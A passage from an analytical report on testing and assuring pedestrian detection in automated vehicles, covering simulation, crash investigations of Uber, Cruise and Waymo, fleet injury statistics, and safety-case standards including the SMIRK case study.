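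Police records also contain few details about pedestrians. For *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users*, Waymo worked with the dashcam maker Nexar to reconstruct 335 collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists in six US cities. Collision speed and injury risk varied with how surprising the person's behaviour was, how well the driver could see, and whether the vehicle was turning. Waymo estimated injuries using models that were built from thousands of German crashes and account for the person's age, sex and size relative to the vehicle.

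The videos include collisions that nobody reported to the police, and show how people move just before a car hits them. Waymo suggests that developers use the data to test their software in simulation before deployment. The 335 collisions came from more than 500 million miles of driving, but dividing 335 by those miles gives a crash rate only if the data include every such collision that occurred in them.

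Reconstructing a crash lets a developer compare its software with a model of how a sober, attentive driver would have reacted. Crash statistics cannot provide this comparison because nobody knows how many miles such people drive, which is needed to calculate their crash rate. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

A reconstruction usually supplies positions and speeds, not the images and lidar data that the automated car's sensors would have recorded. If the simulator gives the software the pedestrian's position directly, the test covers braking and steering but not detection. Staging the crash on a track with a dummy provides real sensor data, but only for a few runs and without the variety of real people.

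### Synthetic images and world models

A simulator has to produce sensor data to test the detector itself. CARLA, for example, models a street in three dimensions and calculates what each camera and lidar would record. Each person's exact position is already in the simulation, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The developer can also vary the weather and light, as Pathiraja and colleagues did in their fairness tests.

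Another way is to use a generative model trained on real images, which can add a person to a recorded street or create a new scene from a description. Training on synthetic objects that Lee and colleagues generated with VERIA improved detection of rare classes, but this does not show that a detector that finds synthetic people will find real ones.

World models go further by generating what happens next. Given recent sensor data and the car's next action, the model predicts what the sensors will record a moment later, and repeats this for several seconds or longer. Unlike a recording, the generated scene changes if the car brakes earlier. Examples include NVIDIA's Cosmos and Wayve's GAIA-2, both from 2025, and the Waymo World Model from 2026.

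Generative models learn from data that contains few of the cases developers most need. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to the top prize in a lottery, which is too rare to appear in a typical sample of tickets. A model trained on thousands of examples of adults crossing the road, but almost none of children falling over in the road, may generate a fall that looks convincing but is wrong. General image data can help with appearance, but it doesn't measure how a person's coat reflects laser light, so the model still has to estimate that.

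The labels can also be wrong. If a developer requests an image of a child half hidden behind a van and the model generates one in which she is completely hidden, a detector that correctly reports no pedestrian will be scored as missing her. Like human labelling errors, such mistakes limit the recall that the test can confirm, however many images the model produces. A second model can check the images, but it may reject those showing the unusual people the developer wanted to include.

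If the same generator makes both the training and test images, the detector can learn to spot people by the small traces the generator leaves around them. It can then score well on new synthetic images by relying on traces that real images do not contain. A developer should therefore keep some real images of the same rare situation for the final test, even if there are only a few.

### The gap between simulated and real sensors

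Simulated camera images differ from real ones in ways that affect a neural network but may be hard for a person to see. Real lenses scatter light from headlights, wet roads reflect it, and sensors add noise in the dark. Black or wet clothing weakens lidar returns. A simulator has to imitate each of these effects, so its developer has to know about them in advance. A simulator that draws reflective strips simply as bright patches may not reproduce whatever kept two of the three cars in the IIHS clothing tests from braking.

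Simulated people may also move too predictably. An animated child who always runs at the same speed and swings their arms the same way tests the tracker and the prediction stage less thoroughly than real children would.

These differences can produce errors in both directions. The detector may fail in simulation because the image looks artificial, or succeed because the simulator has left out glare that would have blinded it. The developer can measure both kinds of error by recreating simulated scenes on a track, but must include scenes the car passed in simulation as well as those it failed.

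An invented example shows why. A car fails 100 of 10,000 simulated scenes and passes the other 9,900. Engineers recreate 20 scenes from each group on a track. The car fails 12 of the 20 scenes that it failed in simulation, and 1 of the 20 that it passed. Applying these proportions to all the scenes gives an estimated 60 real failures that the simulator found and 495 that it missed. An engineer who recreated only the simulated failures would conclude that most of them were real, but would not discover that the simulator had missed most of the real failures.

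The figure of 495 is very uncertain. With 1 failure in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Narrowing that range takes many more track runs of scenes that look safe, which are the runs simulation was meant to avoid.

Developers can reduce the gap by replaying real sensor data and changing only part of it, for example by moving a recorded pedestrian closer to the road. The street, the light and the noise are then real. But the further they move the pedestrian, the more of the scene the software has to generate, including the side of the pedestrian that the camera did not record.

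Waymo also uses its crash record after deployment to check the methods it used to approve the software. If the approved cars crashed much more often than expected, something in the simulations or the other tests must have been wrong. But a good crash record does not confirm each simulated result, because the cars may never have encountered the situations where the simulator was inaccurate.

### Why a search for failures gives no failure rate

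Stress testing, synthetic images and searches through fleet recordings can turn up hundreds of failures. The number found depends on how hard the developer looked, so it is a poor measure of how often the car will fail on the road. A developer that finds 500 failures may have a worse car than one that finds 50, or it may have searched more effectively.

Fleet recordings have the advantage of covering a known number of miles. Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters, and a program flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. Annotators check all 1,000 and find 20 misses. The miss rate is at least 1 in 5,000, but the other 99,000 encounters may contain more misses. If annotators check a random 3,000 of those and find none, then by the rule of three, their miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 99 more misses. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 840.

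Annotators cannot narrow that range by checking more flagged encounters, because they have already seen them all. To lower the upper limit on the remaining misses from 99 to 10, they would have to check nearly 30,000 unflagged encounters and find no misses there either. They would also need a way to spot people the car's own software had overlooked.

When a developer finds a failure in simulation, they have to find out how often the situation occurs on the road. Say a simulated car always hits a child who crouches behind a van and then runs out. If the situation occurs once every 10 billion miles, it accounts for 3% of the illustrative limit of one pedestrian collision per 300 million miles. If it occurs once every 10 million miles, it alone causes 30 times as many collisions as the limit allows.

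Risky situations, such as a child crouching behind a van, are much easier to count than collisions because they can occur without one. If one such child appeared every 10 million miles, a fleet that had driven 300 million miles would have recorded about 30, enough to estimate the frequency to within roughly a third. The developer can combine that frequency with how often the car fails in a realistic simulation to get a collision rate that it could not have measured directly. But the fleet can count only the children its sensors recorded, so it would miss a child who stayed hidden behind the van until the car had passed.

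## Crash investigations, company documents and fleet records

After a crash, investigators can often use the car's logs to work out which stage of the driving system failed. Three crashes between automated cars and pedestrians have fairly detailed public records: Uber's in Tempe, Cruise's in San Francisco, and one in January 2026 in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the accounts published so far, all three systems had detected the person before the impact.

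| Stage | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.6 seconds before impact | Before impact; afterwards only her legs, briefly | As she emerged, according to Waymo |
| Classification | Never "pedestrian" | Failed after impact | No failure reported |
| Tracking and prediction | Lost her history at each new label and predicted the wrong path | Failed to track her after impact | No failure reported |
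| Response | Waited one second, then barely braked | Braked hard, then pulled over and dragged her | Braked hard; approach speed in dispute |

### Tempe: several faults in one crash

Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman crossing the road, and each time it dropped her earlier positions. Uber later changed the software to keep them, but that alone might not have saved her. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use her recent movement. Both times it still wrongly predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because it had labelled her a vehicle the first time and a bicycle the second.

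Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision either. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited how quickly the braking could build up, so braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. The police calculated that the car could slow at 9 metres per second squared on that road. If the software had braked that hard, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, the car would still have hit her at about 19 mph.

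Recognising her early would have helped far more. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified her and started to brake more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is plausible, because 3.9 seconds before impact the car was still 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. But Uber's engineers knew the details of this crash when they changed the software, so their result shows that they fixed this case but doesn't show how many similar ones remained.

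The crash also shows what lidar and radar can add at night. In the recording from the system's forward camera, the woman became visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car was about 38 metres away and too close to stop within Uber's limits. However, NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than it appeared in footage from another camera in the car.

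The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. She had looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and included the software's inability to classify the pedestrian only in its detailed findings. A researcher who sorted crashes by probable cause would put this one under driver distraction and undercount perception failures.

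### San Francisco: the right response to a different crash

Cruise's robotaxi detected a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, and braked hard before it hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over makes sense after a side impact from another car because it clears the lane, but a car that has hit a pedestrian should stay where it is. A per-encounter recall test would probably have counted her as detected, because such a test ends before the car has to respond to a collision.

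According to SFist's *Cruise recalling self driving robotaxis nationwide amidst report vehicles had safety issues* (2023), the safety recall covered cases in which the collision-detection software might make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. Cruise could correct that decision without improving pedestrian detection. But the failure to track the woman after the impact also mattered, because if the car had kept tracking her legs, it would have had a second reason not to move.

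The public first heard an account that left out the dragging. Two weeks after the crash, Fortune (2023) cited an NHTSA report that the robotaxi had stopped but still made contact with the woman. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators, and filed the resulting report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The report gives "internet connectivity issues" as part of the reason officials did not see everything Cruise meant to show them, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre. The commentary also argues that describing the crash as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian is as incomplete as Cruise's first public statement.

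AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2024) notes that Cruise received a $500,000 fine in November 2024 over how it reported the crash to NHTSA. A company's crash data are the best evidence of what its software did, but investigators depend on the company to hand over all the data.

### What Cruise's documents said about children

In November 2023 The Intercept, an American news site, published extracts from internal Cruise documents about "small VRUs", the company's term for children. According to the documents, Cruise had no "high-precision Small VRU classifier" and "low exposure to small VRUs". In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it at 28 mph. Cruise acknowledged that its cars had sometimes temporarily lost track of children at the roadside in simulation, but said it had seen the problem only in testing and had fixed it. The company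 had people label children and ran fewer cars in the daytime.

Cruise replied that its cars detected children but did not classify them as children. It estimated the risk of hitting a child at one collision per 300 million miles.

That reply is consistent with most of the documents. A car can find every child and label them all "pedestrian", which would give it perfect recall for people and zero recall for the "child" label. It would then brake for a child in the road, but nothing would prompt it to slow down for one on the pavement. If Cruise's engineers used "precision" in its technical sense, the wording of the documents also suggests that Cruise could have used an imprecise classifier, which would label many adults as children, and accepted the delays.

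The dummy test is also consistent with Cruise's reply, but it is not reassuring, because the word "detected" does not specify how far away the dummy was when the car first detected it. On the earlier stopping-distance assumptions, a car at 28 mph needs about 17 metres to stop. If the car first detected the dummy at five metres, the collision was unavoidable, even though a test on still images would count the detection as a success. If it detected the dummy at 40 metres, something went wrong after detection.

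The simulated failures were in tracking. If a car loses track of a child on the pavement, even briefly, its software may have to predict the child's path without her earlier positions, as Uber's software did with a pedestrian in Tempe.

Human labels can supply training data and help count how often cars encounter children, but labelling alone would not have made a car better at detecting the child in front of it, because a person cannot label a child fast enough for the car to brake. Running fewer cars by day is a sensible precaution while the software has a known weakness. It reduces the number of children the fleet encounters and lowers the collision rate per mile, but it does not change recall.

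NHTSA had already begun investigating in October 2023 whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), describes the allegation as a failure to exercise "appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway". The evidence included a video that, according to the person who posted it, showed a Cruise car running a stop sign and nearly hitting two mothers and their children. 404 Media's *Feds have no idea how many times Cruise driverless cars hit pedestrians* quotes the agency's admission that the total number of relevant incidents was "unknown". The article says this was mainly because the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by automated cars.

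### What one collision per 300 million miles could rest on

Cruise's driving record was far too short to support its estimate of one collision with a child per 300 million miles. In October 2023 the company cited 5 million miles of driving. Even if its cars had not hit a child in that distance, the rule of three would support only an upper limit of one such collision per 1.7 million miles. Cruise would have had to drive 900 million miles without hitting a child, 180 times as far as it had, to confirm its estimate directly.

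The estimate must therefore have come from a calculation, probably combining how often cars met children in dangerous situations with how often the software failed in simulation. Cruise published no such calculation with the figure, but an invented example shows how fragile one would be. If the cars had five critical encounters with children in 5 million miles, and the software failed in 1 of every 300 simulated versions of such encounters, multiplying the two rates would give one collision per 300 million miles.

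But five encounters are too few to measure a rate. The expected number in 5 million miles could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, which puts the collision rate between one per 920 million miles and one per 130 million. Cruise's phrase about low exposure to children describes this shortage of data. Errors in the simulation add further uncertainty. If the real software failed in 1 of every 30 encounters instead of 1 in 300, the collision rate would be one per 30 million miles.

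Cruise's estimate also looks optimistic compared with human driving. Waymo estimates that average human drivers on the streets its cars use would have about one injury crash with a pedestrian every 2.9 million miles. If one in ten of those pedestrians were a child, that would be one child every 29 million miles, and Cruise's estimate would make its cars about ten times better than human drivers. Cruise said that its record outperformed comparable human drivers, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 analysis of crashes in San Francisco, found that its driverless cars had a significantly higher overall crash rate than the human benchmark. Their rate of crashes with vulnerable road users did not differ dramatically from that of human drivers.

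Cruise's cars could still have had a tenfold advantage with children if they seldom drove where and when children were present. The figure would then reflect the company's schedule as much as its software, and it would have worsened as soon as Cruise put more cars on the road during the day.

Cruise never drove enough miles to test it. After the San Francisco crash, the company halted its driverless service and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's remaining technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

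### Santa Monica: a child from behind an SUV

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. It turned left onto a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one, crossed quickly in front of it and behind a large SUV, and ran into the Waymo's path. The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with the area around its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the source for this account.

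Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. The company's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives a speed of 6 mph. The preliminary NTSB account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives neither the impact speed nor the moment of detection, so for now the claim that detection worked depends on Waymo's account alone. The NTSB could settle the question with a timeline like the one it published for Tempe, but in September 2026 its page still carried only the preliminary findings.

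### Would an attentive driver have hit her harder?

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A small delay in braking accounts for the difference between that speed and the car's 6 mph. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human driver starts braking about 2.3 metres later than the car did, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

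A delay of that size is plausible, and a real driver's might be longer. The earlier examples assumed that an attentive driver takes one second to react and an automated car takes half a second. With those reaction times, the driver would have hit the child at 17 mph, before starting to brake. The model's estimated impact speed of 14 mph would drop to about 12 mph if its driver reacted a tenth of a second faster, and rise to about 16 mph if the driver reacted a tenth of a second slower. Any estimate for a single crash should therefore include a range.

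A larger limitation is that the comparison starts when the child appears, with the imagined driver apparently already doing 17 mph. An attentive parent on the school run might have been driving more slowly because they could see the queue, the other children and the crossing guard. Waymo's model of a driver with eyes on the conflict can test how quickly the car reacted to the conflict, but not whether the car should have been going slower beforehand.

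### Should the car have been going slower?

The car was traveling well below the 25-mph speed limit at the crash site, but it had left a 15-mph zone only about 40 feet, or roughly two seconds, earlier.

Those two miles per hour may have made the difference. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from any speed up to:

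√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

At 15 mph, the car would have stopped just short of the child, assuming that she appeared at the same distance and the car reacted equally fast. This holds whatever the braking rate was. A small reduction in speed could therefore have helped as much as the car's advantage in reaction time. The calculation does not prove that the car would have missed her, because the published speeds are approximate and the outcome also depends on when she crossed.

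NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the agency's investigation on 28 January. As in the Cruise case, the agency set out to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", here given the school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians nearby. It also planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits there, and what this car did after the impact.

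Neither investigation began with a rule for how much caution is appropriate. One way to define appropriate caution is by how close to the car a hidden child could appear. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 5 metres from about 12 mph and within 10 metres from about 20 mph. A developer could require its cars to stay below the speed at which they can stop for anyone who might step out. Such a rule would make robotaxis very slow if it applied to every parked car in a city, but outside a school at drop-off time it would add a few seconds on a short stretch of road where the map and time of day already indicate that children are likely.

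Local opinion divided along similar lines. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that critics want the service suspended, while some local advocates defend the company. The defenders judge how the car responded once the child appeared. Many of the criticisms concern the car's presence and speed near a school, and would apply even if detection had been perfect.

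A second federal inquiry concerns caution around children and involves no failure to detect them. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The law requires drivers to wait at these signals even if they see no one, because children may be crossing. Waymo issued a safety recall in December 2025 and said its corrected software had been on every car since 17 November.

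On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. According to The Machine Record (2026), an online case registry, Waymo's original filing reported no collisions. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports. These incidents would not appear in a count of injured pedestrians, although each removed a protection that children depend on.

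### Waymo's record of pedestrian injuries

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless miles and compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows data from two successive releases on pedestrian crashes that led to a reported injury.

| | Through March 2026 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 220.6 million | 271.3 million |
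| Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes | 6 | 7 |
| Expected for human drivers | 81 | 93 |
| Reduction | 93% | 93% |

Waymo marks the reduction as statistically significant, but its page does not show a confidence interval for pedestrians. Based on the 7 crashes observed, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same distance is 2.8 to 14.4. If the human figure of 93 is exact, the reduction is between 84% and 97%.

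The human figure is an estimate based on police records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That 32% is a national estimate for all kinds of injury crash, so it may be wrong for pedestrian crashes in these cities. Without the correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 63 crashes instead of 93, but Waymo's reduction would still be 89%.

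The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with current traffic rather than with the attentive driver used in Waymo's own Santa Monica estimate. It also counts all injuries equally, from a bruise to a death. By Waymo's published criteria, the Santa Monica crash should be one of the seven, and it would count the same as a crash that left someone paralysed.

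Even so, an error would have to be very large to account for a 93% reduction. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than average human drivers on these streets, but it does not show that they meet a strict safety target. Seven crashes in 271.3 million miles is one every 39 million miles, nearly eight times the illustrative limit of one pedestrian collision per 300 million miles. Some of those seven may have been unavoidable for any car, so the excess cannot be attributed to the detector or any other component.

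### Independent checks and missing children

Waymo produced that comparison itself, though it used public crash reports so that others could repeat the work. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a separate check. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own overall figure of 82%, though the two analyses cover different periods and handle unreported crashes differently.

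The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The study gives no separate result for pedestrians.

IIHS is more critical of the federal data than of Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. For every other fleet, researchers can count crashes but cannot calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. That method covers every company that files reports, but a fleet with the same mix of crashes as human drivers could still crash ten times as often.

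Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results are therefore limited evidence about roads elsewhere, though this does not undermine a comparison with human drivers in the same areas. After the Santa Monica crash, Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo "doesn't have a great track record" of sharing its data in recent months. His example was a December 2025 incident in which many of its cars blocked streets, rather than a crash.

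Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study separates children from adults. Waymo's total is only seven crashes, so the result for children could be very different. Suppose that a tenth of the 93 expected crashes, or about nine, would have involved a child. If the nine-year-old in Santa Monica was the only child in Waymo's seven crashes, the reduction for children is 89%, with an interval from about 40% to almost 100%. If three of the seven involved children, the reduction falls to 68%, with an interval from 6% to 93%. Waymo could publish the ages in broad bands, and police records could supply a matching benchmark. At the current rate of about one pedestrian injury every 39 million miles, a precise answer for children would still take years.

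### Why crash records do not give recall

Crash records leave out nearly all the pedestrians needed to calculate recall. At an illustrative rate of one critical encounter every 10,000 miles, Waymo's cars would have had about 27,000 in 271.3 million miles. The seven injury crashes are not enough to determine how many people the detector missed in the other encounters.

Two imaginary fleets could have that record for different reasons. In the first, the detector misses 14 people; seven get out of the way and the cars injure the other seven. In the second, the detector finds everyone, but the cars pass parked vehicles too fast and injure seven people. Per-encounter recall is 99.95% in the first fleet and 100% in the second. The first fleet needs a better detector, because it misses one person in about 1,900, nearly eight times the allowance of one in 15,000. The second fleet's cars need to slow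 down when passing parked vehicles, since a better detector would not prevent those injuries.

A fleet with a weak detector can also have a low injury count if its cars drive cautiously, meet few people or share the road with alert pedestrians. A fleet with a strong detector can have a high count if it works around schools and bars, where it will meet more people who behave unpredictably. Crash rates are therefore not a reliable way to rank fleets' detectors.

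Investigations of individual crashes give more detail but cover only drives that ended badly. Uber's software discarded an object's history every time it changed the object's label, so it must have done the same on many drives that ended safely. The investigation shows how that fault contributed to one death, but not how often it occurred or how often it was harmless. The three crashes in this section are also not a representative sample, because investigators and reporters concentrated on them for who was hurt, where, and which company was involved. All three systems had detected the person, but this does not show that outright misses are rare among crashes in general.

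A crash gives a developer a specific fault to look for. Uber could search its recordings for every object whose label changed and check how often the predicted path was wrong. Cruise could have replayed minor collisions to see how often its software misread the direction of an impact. Estimating per-encounter recall requires a random sample of ordinary encounters, most of which ended safely. People must also have labelled everyone in view independently of the car's software. Waymo's public downloads list its crashes and miles but contain no such sample.

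## A complete safety case and the dispute over what is enough

Image tests, track tests, simulations and crash records each provide part of the evidence on whether a vehicle will detect people in its path. A safety case must combine this evidence into one argument that an outsider can check. Developers seldom publish a complete safety case, but Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian-braking system, along with its code, images and test reports. They concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their published counts show that it fell short of one and often rejected one kind of pedestrian at close range.

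### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim about what is safe and under what conditions, evidence in the form of test results, reviews and records, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its car brakes reliably for pedestrians on city streets by day, and offers a recall of 99% on 50,000 images as evidence. The developer must then argue that those images represent the streets, that 99% is enough, and that the rest of the car will act on a detection in time. If any of these steps fails, the claim can be false even if the recall figure is correct.

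*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a diagram. It breaks a large claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence supports each, and it states the assumptions separately. A critic can then dispute one box in the diagram instead of the whole case.

The diagrams are part of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building a safety case for one machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The developer defines the component's role in the vehicle, turns the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable ones, collects data, trains the model, verifies it on data not used in its development, and tests it inside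 the complete system. If any stage fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

The top claim in an AMLAS safety case is that the component meets the safety requirements set by the vehicle's designers. The case assumes those requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption. If the designers require too little recall, the developer can complete all six AMLAS stages and still supply a detector that makes the car unsafe.

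Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector to show how a requirement can also weaken when it is translated into a target for a model. They start with the number of signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, divide by the number of signs on the route, and allow for each sign appearing in many frames. From this they derive a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, although they do not give the intermediate figures. They then replace this and two other requirements with a single one, that the model's mean average precision be at least 0.90.

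An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector finds 95% of the signs. A detector that finds 90% of them and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes the test on the model but fails the requirement that the test was derived from. Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. Measuring recall at the threshold the car will use would be simpler in this case.

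### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an international specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that learn from data, which can fail because of gaps in the training images as well as broken parts or coding errors. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for such a component, show that the data suit those requirements, monitor the component after release and write an assurance argument. Like AMLAS, it leaves developers to set the required recall.

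UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the complete automated vehicle from design to retirement. Philip Koopman, whose argument about rare surprises appeared earlier, led the drafting. The standard lists subjects that a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass marks and prescribes no particular tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether the claims in the case still hold once the vehicles are in use.

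A developer could use AMLAS for the pedestrian detector, ISO/PAS 8800 for its place in the car's development, and UL 4600 for the vehicle as a whole. None of the three sets a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

### A braking system built for inspection

SMIRK brakes a simulated Audi on a rural road. Its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. SMIRK does not have to detect anyone sitting or lying on the road.

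When the car's radar detects an object with a time to collision (TTC) under four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A final set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

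The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. It learned from images in the training set, so it should rebuild familiar things well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK measures the difference between the original and rebuilt images and rejects the detection if the difference exceeds a set limit. This is meant to prevent ghost braking for a cone or a box that YOLOv5 has mistaken for a person.

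Each check after the radar can only stop the car from braking. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the camera software does not run detection for them, so SMIRK's recall figures apply only to people the radar has already found. Radar detection is also easier in the simulator than in reality, because Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian, including the child, the same radar signature.

| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
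|---|---|
| Scope | Identified missed pedestrians and ghost braking as the hazards |
| Requirements | Set limits on misses, false positives, position errors and speed |
| Data | Simulated eight human figures and five geometric shapes |
| Learning | Trained YOLOv5 on three of the figures and one shape |
| Verification | Tested it on 208,884 images of three other figures and two other shapes |
| Deployment | Ran 38 basic scenarios in the simulator, then varied them |

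The team sensibly had the model verified by engineers from a company that had not developed it, and used different figures in the training and verification images. The three verification figures were a businesswoman, a road worker and a boy, so the training images included no children.

The simulated setting limits what all this can show about real roads. *SMIRK*, the project page of RISE, the Swedish institute responsible for the system, says that the safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces and assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262. It also says that SMIRK must not be used in a real vehicle.

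### Where SMIRK's requirements came from

The main requirement is to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, a figure the team took from York's guidance. Hawkins and colleagues state that the examples in that guidance are only meant to clarify the method. Borg and colleagues checked that the figure worked for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. These checks show that 93% was achievable, but they don't show that missing the other 7% is acceptable.

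Two further limits follow earlier research on monitors for neural networks. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and may produce false positives within 80 metres in at most 0.1% of images. Missing 7% is the same as finding 93%, so SMIRK may miss as large a share of pedestrians at 20 metres as at 75, although the car has far less time to recover from a miss at 20.

The team set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 because this gave about 0.1% false positives on images held back from training. Those images included cylinders, which the detector had also seen in training. On the verification images, which included unfamiliar pyramids, it produced twice as many false positives as allowed. The system could meet the requirement only with the out-of-distribution detector switched on.

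### What the verification found

The table gives the results as Borg and colleagues report them, except that the last row shows the share of sequences that passed instead of the share that failed. A sequence is five consecutive frames, or half a second.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% identified within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
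| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At least 99% of sequences with no more than one miss | 99.87% | 97.7% |

Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, so recall fell from 99.9% to 98.0%. The paper prints the second recall figure as 99.05%, but the counts beside it and the F1 score in the same row both give 98.0%.

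The tradeoff is worse than these totals suggest, because about half of the original 330 false positives were boxes around the boy that fitted too badly to count as correct. Braking for them would have been right. The monitor prevented roughly 165 false detections of pyramids, but it also made SMIRK overlook a real person in 2,762 more images.

For people the paper calls "occluded", recall fell from 84% to 78%. The term is misleading because it means that the person's bounding box touches the edge of the image, as when someone walks into view. SMIRK's simulated world has no parked cars to hide behind, so the figure does not measure recall for a child stepping out from behind a van.

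SMIRK detected the boy well at the distances that matter most for its task. With the monitor on, it found him in 99.4% of images within 80 metres and 76% beyond that. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so it rarely has to act on anything farther away. But all 50,696 images within 80 metres show the same boy in the same jeans and sweatshirt. They are good evidence about the effects of distance and angle, though for children in general they are a sample of one.

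### The road worker

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome data slice, and show that SMIRK still meets its requirements for them. With the monitor on, the road worker is a bigger problem than children in this table, which counts missed images at all distances.

| Figure | Detector alone | With the monitor | Added by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
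| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

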